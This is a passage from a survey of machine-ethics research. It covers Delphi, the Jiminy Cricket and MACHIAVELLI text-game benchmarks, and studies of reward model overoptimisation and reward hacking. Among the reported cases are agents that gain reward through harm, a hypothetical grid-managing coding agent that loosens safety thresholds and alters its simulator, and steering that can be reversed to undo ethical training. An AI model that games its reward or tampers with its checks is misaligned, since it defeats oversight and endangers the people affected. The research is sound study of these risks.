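Jiang and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in which a philosopher would collect many people's judgments about many cases and look for the patterns behind them. They argue that learning from examples reduces the influence of researchers' own values, since nobody has to choose the principles. They add that principles often conflict. For example, "it is wrong to lie" conflicts with "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" when someone considers a kind lie. Learning from verdicts avoids this difficulty, which Ross also faced, by skipping the step from duties to verdict.

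Rawls later amended his method because people can share a prejudice. In the amended version, called reflective equilibrium, people can revise their judgments and their principles of justice in light of each other. Jiang and colleagues accept this and present Delphi as only the half of this method that starts from judgments. They also concede that the Norm Bank mainly reflects the views of educated white Americans, though they cite research in law, anthropology and psychology suggesting that people across cultures agree on much of morality.

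Rawls's philosopher can write down the patterns she finds, so other people can dispute them or compare them with a principle of justice. Delphi's patterns are spread over 11 billion parameters, which weakens the appeal to Rawls. Researchers can correct its verdicts by adding training data, as Jiang and colleagues did, but they can't find the generalisation behind a bad verdict and revise it.

The two sides disagree most sharply about whether Delphi only describes people's moral judgments or also prescribes. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as predicting people's judgments, and they released the Norm Bank without endorsing the judgments in it. Talat and colleagues answer that any model that produces moral judgments is prescriptive, whatever its makers intend, because a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be. Much of this disagreement depends on how the output is worded.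 "Most American crowdworkers would call this rude" is a description that a survey could check, but people say "it's rude" to criticise someone.

How people use Delphi's output matters even more. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences from a story-writing model, and other researchers used it to steer agents in text games. In both cases, the verdicts affected what another system did, so Delphi was no longer only describing people's moral judgments.

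Talat and colleagues direct the same criticism at ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. ETHICS is both a source for the Norm Bank and a test, with separate tasks for justice, deontology (the ethics of duty), virtue, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The utilitarian task has a known standard, so someone can accept that a label is correct by that standard and still reject utilitarianism. The common-sense task, which supplied the scenarios for the Norm Bank, has no stated theory, and its labels are simply verdicts. Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi learned the ETHICS tasks from 100 examples each better than its base models did. Delphi's training evidently helps with tasks based on several moral theories, but this result does not show which theory, if any, its own verdicts follow.

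Finally, Talat and colleagues argue that nobody is accountable for Delphi's verdicts. The crowdworkers could defend their own judgments, but they don't control the new verdicts Delphi derives from those judgments, and usually don't know about them. European data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions, but a moral prediction deep inside a larger system would be hard to contest. Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that, like seat belts, protect people without making moral judgments.

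Jiang and colleagues think that regulation and human supervision can't fully keep up with modern AI, so systems also need to be informed by human values. They say Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They have released the code, models and data, which lets outsiders examine Delphi but does not settle who would be responsible if someone acted on a bad verdict. They seem to have met one complaint, that computer scientists had done the work almost alone, since the later versions have a philosopher, Regina Rini, as a co-author.

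### When a few words change

The bear examples suggest that Delphi can respond correctly to a few added words. Several general-purpose language models did badly on a similar test by Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They changed a few words in each of 30 short moral scenarios, usually changing the meaning a lot. For example, they replaced "wrongfully" with "rightfully" in "worked on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners". Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both sets.

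On average, people gave the campaign for wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.60 and the campaign for rightfully convicted ones −1.35. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave them 3.86 and 3.81. The overall results were:

| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
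| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, did no better than Llama itself. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the *reworded* scenarios had a correlation of 0.98 (not shown in the table) with people's ratings of the *original* ones, so it was rating the scenarios almost as if the wording had not changed.

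Some of the new scenarios are very odd, such as one in which somebody "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". A model might reasonably read that as a mistake, but the instructions told both people and models that strange wording was deliberate. The correlation of 0.99 on the original wording did not predict what happened when a few words changed. The study did not include Delphi, and the models it tested are now old, but it gives a good reason to distrust a moral score that has been checked only on familiar cases.

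High correlations can also conceal differences when the wording stays the same. Correlation doesn't measure the level or spread of ratings, so a model that halved every human rating would still have a correlation of 1 with the human ratings. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites an experiment in which the average ratings of people and a model were almost perfectly correlated, although the model's ratings differed from the human average on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range. In the paper's own comparison of how people and models judge someone's decision to disclose information, the models saw the disclosure as more prosocial and less hostile than people did.

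A consistent score stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), whose models include GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, paraphrased a sample of moral dilemmas twice. Depending on the model and the set of paraphrases, the most common answer was the same for all three wordings in only 50 to 75% of dilemmas. The models still ranked the dilemmas in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.87. Their rankings are therefore much more dependable than any single rating, which matters if a developer wants to use a fixed score as a cut-off.

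### Adding rules to Delphi

The journal version does add explicit rules, in a system called Delphi-Hybrid. Jiang and colleagues wanted to supply some of the principles that Rawls's later method calls for, and to let people see how the system reaches a verdict. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it works as follows:

1. It paraphrases the sentence and splits it into parts, here "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
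2. It collects Delphi's verdicts on the sentence, the paraphrases and the parts.
3. A second model, COMET, infers what the event probably involves, such as killing or protecting someone. Hand-written rules then turn these inferences into further verdicts. The rules come from ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain".
4. It links any two verdicts that are logically inconsistent, discards some of them to reduce the inconsistency, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

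To decide what to discard, the system maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. The second sum adds a point for each inconsistent pair unless the system keeps both verdicts. Delphi's verdicts on the whole sentence and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from the rules have a weight of 1.

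Discarding a verdict therefore subtracts its weight from the score and adds one point for each conflict removed. Ties aside, a rule's verdict is discarded if it conflicts with two or more of the remaining verdicts, while Delphi's verdict on the whole sentence is discarded only if it conflicts with four or more. So "Do not kill" counts as one verdict among many and can't override the others on its own. This may suit the bear example, but it is a weak form of the correction by principles that Rawls had in mind.

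The rules raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged queries from the public demo that had given Delphi trouble, but lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. They improved traceability more than accuracy. For "mass genocide for greater good", a reader can see that "achieve a greater good" counted as positive, that "mass genocide" and the rule against killing counted as negative, and which verdicts the system threw out before it reached a negative result. If a rule gave a wrong result, someone can find it and change it.

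But most of the verdicts in the graph come from Delphi, and the graph does not show why Delphi labeled "mass genocide" negative or "achieve a greater good" positive. The inferences that trigger the rules come from another neural network, COMET, so a rule can misfire when COMET makes a wrong inference about the event. Jiang and colleagues chose the weights of 3 and 1 by testing on development data, but that is not a moral reason to count Delphi's verdict three times as much as the rule against killing.

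## Agents scored for harm in text games: Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI

Delphi scores one described situation at a time, but an agent takes a series of actions, each of which affects what it can do next. Text games are convenient for studying this because the player reads a description of a scene, chooses an action, and reads what happened. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled 25 such games so that they could add up an agent's harm as well as its points. They named the collection Jiminy Cricket, after the insect who serves as Pinocchio's conscience.

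### How Jiminy Cricket labels an action

The games are adventures by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s, and include *Zork* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The player types commands such as "open window" and earns points for solving puzzles and making progress. The points have little to do with morality. In expert walkthroughs, Hendrycks and colleagues labeled 17.2% of the actions that earn points as immoral.

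Jiminy Cricket's labels are in the source code of its games. A team of graduate and undergraduate students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code. Wherever the code produced a morally significant event, they added a marker that the game prints when the event happens. The labels therefore also cover actions that no human player has tried.

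Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and a degree from 1 to 3. Among bad acts towards others, killing a person has degree 3, theft has degree 2, and lying and trespassing have degree 1. A failed attempt is labelled one degree lower than the completed act, with a minimum of 1. An act labelled bad may still be right overall, as with Ross's prima facie duties. For example, breaking into a house is labelled bad even if the player is looking for a kidnapped child.

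An agent's immorality score for a playthrough is the sum of the degrees of its bad acts towards others. This sum is hard to defend because the degrees only rank acts by seriousness, yet adding them makes three lies as bad as a murder. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that one could weight acts like murder 100 times as heavily as acts like theft, but their main results use the unweighted degrees.

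### The artificial conscience

Hendrycks and colleagues started from an existing agent called CALM. In CALM, a language model suggests commands, and a separate network gives each command a Q-value, an estimate of the future points it will lead to. The agent then picks a command at random, with a higher probability for commands with higher Q-values.

The "artificial conscience" is another language model, trained on the common-sense part of ETHICS, which was also one of Delphi's sources. It reads a command as a sentence, such as "I steal the wallet", and returns a score f for how immoral the command is. The agent then uses a corrected value:

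Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the context and a is the command. The term in brackets equals 1 if f(a) is above the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ to 10 and τ to 0.39.

Suppose the agent finds an injured stranger and considers two commands. "Steal the wallet" has a Q-value of 4 and an immorality score of 0.85, and "walk on" has a Q-value of 3 and an immorality score of 0.10. Without the conscience, the agent steals the wallet with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³), or about 0.73. The conscience lowers the Q-value of stealing to −6, which reduces the probability to about 1 in 8,000. An immorality score of 0.40 would have had the same effect, while 0.38 would have had none.

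This crude threshold worked better than a penalty proportional to the score, which made the agent complete less of the games and behave worse. The main results, averaged over all 25 games, were:

| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with the conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with the true labels as its conscience | 0.13 | 3.52% |
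| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The conscience reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. One passage in the paper gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match these figures. The agent given the true labels did far better, so the weak point was the conscience's moral scores rather than the rule for applying them. On a hard test of common-sense morality, the conscience was right only 63.4% of the time. It also scores the command without any description of the scene, so "I take the lamp" gets the same score whoever owns the lamp.

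Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a conscience trained on the utilitarian part of ETHICS. Its total immorality was higher, at 2.44, but its immorality on acts of degree 3, such as murder, was lower, at 0.040 instead of 0.054. It would have scored better overall if murder had been weighted heavily enough, so the choice between the two consciences depends on how much worse murder is than theft, which the degrees were not meant to measure.

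The human expert has by far the worst immorality score, mainly because only the expert finishes the games. Dividing immorality by the percentage completed gives 0.14 for the expert, 0.52 for the agent with the conscience and 0.85 for plain CALM. This comparison is fairer, but the agents earned less than 4% of the available score, so we can only guess how they would behave in the rest of the games.

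### Delphi as a value prior

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, applied the moral score earlier, before their agent, GALAD, started learning a game. GALAD uses Delphi as a "value prior", a source of moral knowledge that shapes the agent. Delphi is too large to consult at every step, so they used it to train the much smaller model that suggests commands.

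This smaller model learns by predicting the commands in transcripts of other games. Delphi estimates the probability that each command is bad in its context, and training multiplies the penalty for failing to predict the command by 1 − P(bad). A command that Delphi gives a 90% chance of being bad counts a tenth as much as one it gives a 0% chance. The model therefore learns less from harmful commands and suggests them less often.

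GALAD had a harm score of 1.26, compared with 1.48 for the agent with the artificial conscience. It also completed slightly more of the games, 3.76% compared with 3.39%. (These harm scores leave out the degrees, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.) Ammanabrolu and colleagues report a 25% reduction in harm relative to the share of the game completed. The harm score itself fell by 15%.

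They also trained a version to prefer the commands that Delphi classified as bad. Its harm score rose to 2.20, and it completed only 3.49% of the games, less than GALAD. Preferring bad commands therefore did not earn the agent more points, at least at this low level of play.

The commands suggested to the agent mattered as much as the artificial conscience. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues kept the conscience but trained the model that suggests commands on more transcripts, the harm score rose from 1.48 to 2.16. The new suggestions made the agent better at the games, but the conscience evidently did not stop it from choosing many harmful ones.

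GALAD's good behaviour is also harder to trace. With the artificial conscience, a developer can list the commands the agent considered and see which ones lost 10 points of value. GALAD may never suggest the harmful command, and then its play shows no sign of Delphi's influence.

### From labels to scores in MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is much larger, with 134 games and more than 572,000 scenes. Players choose from a list instead of typing commands, and they earn points for achievements. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) quotes a scene in which a masked hunter named Renfrew is about to shoot the player when a friend distracts him. The player can shoot Renfrew, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him. Eliminating Renfrew is an achievement, so an agent trained only on reward has an incentive to shoot.

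Language models wrote the labels. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, an account of re-implementing the benchmark, reports that these labels correlated well with labels written by people. Even with a high correlation, the models could still find lies far more often than people do.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, explain how the labels become three scores for a playthrough:

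- *Ethical violations* are the number of scenes in which the agent breaks a moral rule. There are thirteen types, including killing, stealing, deception and breaking promises.
- *Disutility* is the number of scenes in which the agent's action makes other characters worse off.
- *Power* is a sum of ratings for the agent's physical impact, money, influence on others' well-being and social influence.

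Each total is then divided by the average for an agent that chooses at random, and multiplied by 100. If the random agent lies in 8 scenes per playthrough and a trained agent lies in 6, the trained agent's deception score is 75. This makes different games and types of harm easier to compare, but it hides the amounts. A killing score of 100 could mean one death per game or twenty. The random agent is also not a moral standard, since it shoots Renfrew a third of the time by chance. Because the scores are totals, an agent can lower them by reaching a bad ending early, before it has many chances to do harm.

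### Steering an agent after training

In a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, Mujtaba and colleagues compared several agents on ten of the games. Some learned each game by playing it for reward, either with or without an artificial conscience. Others were language-model agents prompted with the scene, and in one version the prompt also included an instruction to be kind and honest and not to seek power. The original experiments used GPT-4 for the language-model agents, but Mujtaba and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta.

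Their own method changes the choices of an agent that has already finished training. For each type of harm, they trained a classifier to estimate whether an action involves it. At run time, they convert these estimates into probabilities that favour the least harmful actions, and mix them with the agent's own:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

The number α sets how much influence the classifier has. Suppose the agent would shoot Renfrew with probability 0.7, grab the rifle with probability 0.2 and kick him with probability 0.1, while the killing classifier assigns these actions 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. With α = 0.5, the mixed probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so shooting is still the most likely choice. With α = 0.8, they are 0.22, 0.36 and 0.42, so the agent will most likely kick him.

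The results were:

| Agent | Points (% of available) | Violations | Disutility | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward-trained | 29.7 | 162 | 177 | 164 |
| Reward-trained, with conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 104 | 98 | 101 |
| Llama 2 7B, with ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 101 | 99 |
| Reward-trained, steered with α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 118 | 103 |
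| Reward-trained, steered with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 102 | 96 |
| Reward-trained, steered with α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Reward training more than doubled the points and raised every kind of harm. But the ten games here come from the benchmark's 30 test games, which Pan and colleagues picked because reward-trained agents behaved badly in them. The figures therefore show how much harm reward training can cause rather than how much it causes in a typical game. They also varied widely between games. The reward-trained agent's killing score averaged 162, with a standard deviation of 190.

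The language-model agents were close to random on both points and harm. Pan and colleagues had reported that language-model agents beat the random agent on both, so Llama 2 7B was probably too weak to play well. *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper on reading and controlling what models represent internally, reports that adjusting those representations in Llama 2 chat models changed the models' power and immorality scores in such games.

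Mujtaba and colleagues' steering at α = 0.5 reduced violations by 62 points and power by 67, but the agent lost nearly half its game points. At α = 1, the agent uses nothing it learned about winning and scores no better than the random agent. It does far less of whichever harm it is steered against, with its killing score falling to 50 and its deception score to 65.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method beats the training-time conscience on ethical behaviour. That is true at high values of α, but the conscience balanced points and violations better. With α = 0.2, the steered agent committed about as many violations as the agent with the conscience but earned only 19.2% of the points instead of 27.7%. The comparison isn't perfect, since each steered agent avoids one type of harm and the table averages the violations and power scores over these agents. The main advantage of steering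 is that a developer can choose a type of harm and change α without spending hours retraining an agent for every game.

The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on average, but this overstates how well they detect harm, because most actions involve no harm of a given type. The killing classifier found 94% of killings, but its other figures imply that only about one in nine of the actions it flagged was a killing. Mujtaba and colleagues accept these false alarms because a missed killing is worse than too much caution. That is reasonable in a game, though some of the lost points may come from avoiding harmless actions.

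Agents steered away from killing tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to violence. Most people would consider this an improvement, but a scene with a lie adds as much to a count of violations as a scene with a killing.

The method works equally well for steering agents towards harm. Mujtaba and colleagues applied it this way to agents trained with a conscience. With α = 0.8, the killing score rose from 102 to 163 and the deception score from 98 to 162, about as high as for agents trained without one. They present this as useful when the original training aimed at the wrong values, but it also means that anyone who can flip the sign of a classifier's output can undo the training.

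Swoboda and Lauwaert report that in Pan and colleagues' original experiments, the conscience reduced ten of the thirteen types of violation but increased deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest that ETHICS, on which the conscience was trained, does not clearly label white lies and omissions as immoral. In Mujtaba and colleagues' ten games, however, the conscience reduced both deception and trespassing. Either the weakness depends on the choice of games or it was partly chance.

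### Tracing points to scenes

Dense labels make the harm scores unusually easy to trace. Each label in Jiminy Cricket has a file name, a line number and a description of the event, so a score of 5 might break down into a theft, a failed attempt to kill someone and a lie. Anyone who disagrees with the score can say which of the three should count for less or not at all, whereas Delphi provides no comparable breakdown.

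For MACHIAVELLI, Mujtaba and colleagues built a viewer that draws an agent's path through a game and colours the scenes that contain violations. Users who click through a path can also find scenes where every option is a violation, so the agent loses points whatever it does. Such scenes help explain why even an agent that used the true labels to avoid killing had a killing score of 30.

With this trail, a developer can trace the score to the event, but not to the agent's reasons. The developer can see that the conscience penalised "steal the wallet", but not why its network returned 0.85. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis, replaces the learned conscience with a supervisor that enforces written norms through formal argumentation, a logical method for deciding which conflicting arguments prevail. People can read and dispute these norms, as they can Dargasz's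 rules.

### Intention, context and fiction

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that MACHIAVELLI labels an action by the scene it leads to. If the player shoots at Renfrew, the label is "killing" if he dies and "intending harm", which applies only when the harm has not occurred, if the bullet misses. The player made the same choice for the same reason in both cases and could not have known the outcome. The "killing" label also doesn't separate murder from an accident or self-defence, because the labeller is asked only whether the player kills another character.

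Labels for single events also leave out what happened before. Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested how much this matters in Jiminy Cricket by showing crowdworkers 210 labelled moments, each with the 15 turns before it. The crowdworkers agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the whole label, including whom the act affected and its degree, only 24% of the time. When two of Hendrycks and colleagues' annotators had independently labelled 42 scenarios, their degrees matched in 95% of cases. The annotators applied the scheme consistently, but its labels often differed from crowdworkers' judgments of the act in context. Context does not fully explain this difference, since any two crowdworkers also disagreed 17% of the time about whether an act was good or bad.

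The prompt for MACHIAVELLI's language-model agents contains only the current scene. The benchmark counts broken promises, but the prompt may contain no record of a promise the agent made three scenes earlier.

It is also unclear how much an agent's conduct in a story reveals about its conduct elsewhere. The expert walkthroughs of Jiminy Cricket contain plenty of theft and violence, but this isn't evidence that their writers are thieves. A language model that robs a merchant in a fantasy game may likewise be playing the part it was given, especially if the prompt tells it to collect achievements. Some achievements require cruelty, such as "Kill a Wish", which goes to players who are very mean to a child.

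This objection is weaker for agents trained from scratch on reward, since they have learned only from the game and are not playing a role. Their scores show that agents can learn harmful conduct from a reward when its designers ignore harm, and there is no obvious reason this would happen only in fiction.

For language models, game scores at least measure something different from moral knowledge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the general capability of 26 chat models with their results on safety tests. More capable models did better on ETHICS (a correlation of 0.82) but worse on MACHIAVELLI (about −0.5 for each of the three types of harm). A model can evidently identify theft as wrong and still steal in a game. More capable models may also be better at following the instruction to win.

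Newer models have not clearly reversed this trend. In 2026, *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* tested recent Claude models and found that they often did no better than the random agent. They did significantly worse in a few categories, including vandalism for Opus and spying for Sonnet. Each model played each game only once, and Opus played only 24 of the 30, so the results for single categories are uncertain. Neither *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* nor Ren and colleagues checked whether the models that behaved worst in the games also behaved worst outside them.

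## A proxy reward model tested against a known standard

Jiminy Cricket's true labels made it possible to measure how much harm the artificial conscience let through. A reward model trained on people's comparisons usually has no comparable standard to be checked against, because asking people to judge the policy's answers at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a second reward model in place of the people, which let them measure overoptimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the target score falls.

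### The gold model and its proxies

The experiment, which they ran at OpenAI in 2022, had four steps:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the "gold" model.
2. The gold model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and they marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they kept for testing.
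3. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded what happened to the gold score.

They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, the method Rho and Lee tested. Best-of-n sampling returns whichever of n answers has the highest proxy score, so a larger n means stronger optimisation against the proxy.

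The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score R:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

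The starting policy has a gold score of 0. The constants a and b come from fitting the curves to data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how much early optimisation helps, and b describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart, because strong optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

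### Finding the peak

For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score changes as follows:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

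Most of the benefit comes from choosing among the first ten answers. Choosing from 24 million brings no benefit, even though the winning answer has a higher proxy score than the winners from smaller sets.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is a − b·log d − b, so the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is about 7.4. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

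Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how hard the two methods optimise. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

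### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a lower b. In the example above, halving b to 0.125 would double both the distance to the peak and its height. The constants changed smoothly with proxy size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given size.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

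A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. These were the only two sizes compared. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model did not raise the gold score at any given distance. It only made the policy stop sooner, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

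Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the proxy. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gold score for reinforcement learning is d(a − b·log d + b·log k), which is b·d·log k higher than without retraining. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots.

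Newer models show similar regularities. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their own formula, which accounts for how much preference data the proxy had, explained 97 to 99% of the variation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that larger models also overoptimise less when developers train them directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

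### Mistakes in the gold model

One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As the number of answers grew, the system returned these, among others:

| Answers to choose from | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Scores for a single question are noisy, but the gold score clearly shows a proxy's error on the tornado. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, although most people would say the sponge is the right answer. The experiment cannot count that as an error, because it defines the gold score as correct.

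The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that they measured the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Raters sometimes reward what merely looks right, as when a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The results also might not carry over to human judges if reward models tend to make the same mistakes.

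With a moral score, people may not agree on what the gold model should represent. Tracing doesn't help much either, because following each of the proxy's training labels back to two gold scores doesn't explain why the tornado got 0.90.

### Hackable proxies

Gao and colleagues showed that a proxy can fail. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is certain not to. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from the true reward:

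J_proxy(π₁) < J_proxy(π₂) and J_true(π₁) > J_true(π₂)

Here J is a policy's expected total reward. Suppose someone wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and each room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, even though it gives no reward for the kitchen.

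This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose a care robot can be careless, adequate or excellent, worth 0, 0.5 and 1 under the true reward and 0, 0.8 and 1 under the proxy. Both rewards rank these three policies in the same order. Now add a policy that is excellent with probability 0.6 and careless otherwise. Its expected value is 0.6 under both rewards, so it ranks above the adequate policy under the true reward but below it under the proxy.

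Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and useless ones that rank all policies equally. The result still holds when the agent is limited to policies that are close to the best or close to deterministic. But if the list of policies is finite, some useful and unhackable proxy always exists.

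The definition is very strict because it counts any reversal, however small the difference in value and even if training would never reach the policies involved. It also counts cases where the proxy underrates a policy, which are usually harmless because training is unlikely to find that policy. "Hackable" therefore means that optimisation could go wrong, and Skalse and colleagues stress that it need not.

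Still, the theorem means we can't assume that rewarding one narrow virtue, such as politeness, will never conflict with the rest of morality. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting and then testing the policy before anyone relies on it.

### Stopping before the fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimized proxy rewards in small simulated worlds. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy. They generated the rewards at random, so this percentage is not an estimate for real reward models.

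Their geometric explanation represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and every reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can then move only along it. This movement still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

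This suggests when to stop. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Once the path bends more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction, it may be more than 90° from the true reward, which would then fall. A developer can detect the bend because the proxy rises more slowly. Training should stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward)

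If θ is 30 degrees, for example, training should stop when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate.

The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but stopping early lost 10 to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule protects against the worst reward within the angle, while most other rewards would have kept rising.

The guarantee also fails if the true angle is larger than θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but reliable evaluation, such as expert judgment. For a moral score, that means finding experts whose verdicts everyone accepts as the standard. The gold-model setup avoided this difficulty by defining the gold model's scores as the standard.

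### From a bad proxy to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that manages an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

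The argument compares two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts at random achieves nothing, but does little harm. An agent that is very good at pursuing an arbitrary goal will rearrange the world to suit that goal, and almost any such arrangement is terrible for people. To do better than this, the agent's proxy has to contain enough information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on the amount:

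information ≥ D / p

Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages. If p is small, the proxy must rank many alternatives correctly in case the best ones turn out to be impossible. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v, where V is the lowest acceptable performance and v is roughly the performance of an agent with an arbitrary goal. D is larger when good outcomes are rarer.

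How forbidding the limit is depends on the values of V, v and p. If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not much data. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the proxy has to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D counts only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which is far fewer than a full description unless safe outcomes are astronomically rare. They may be that rare among raw logs of data, since almost all random logs are noise, but a model that can generalise needs few examples to learn that people don't want noise.

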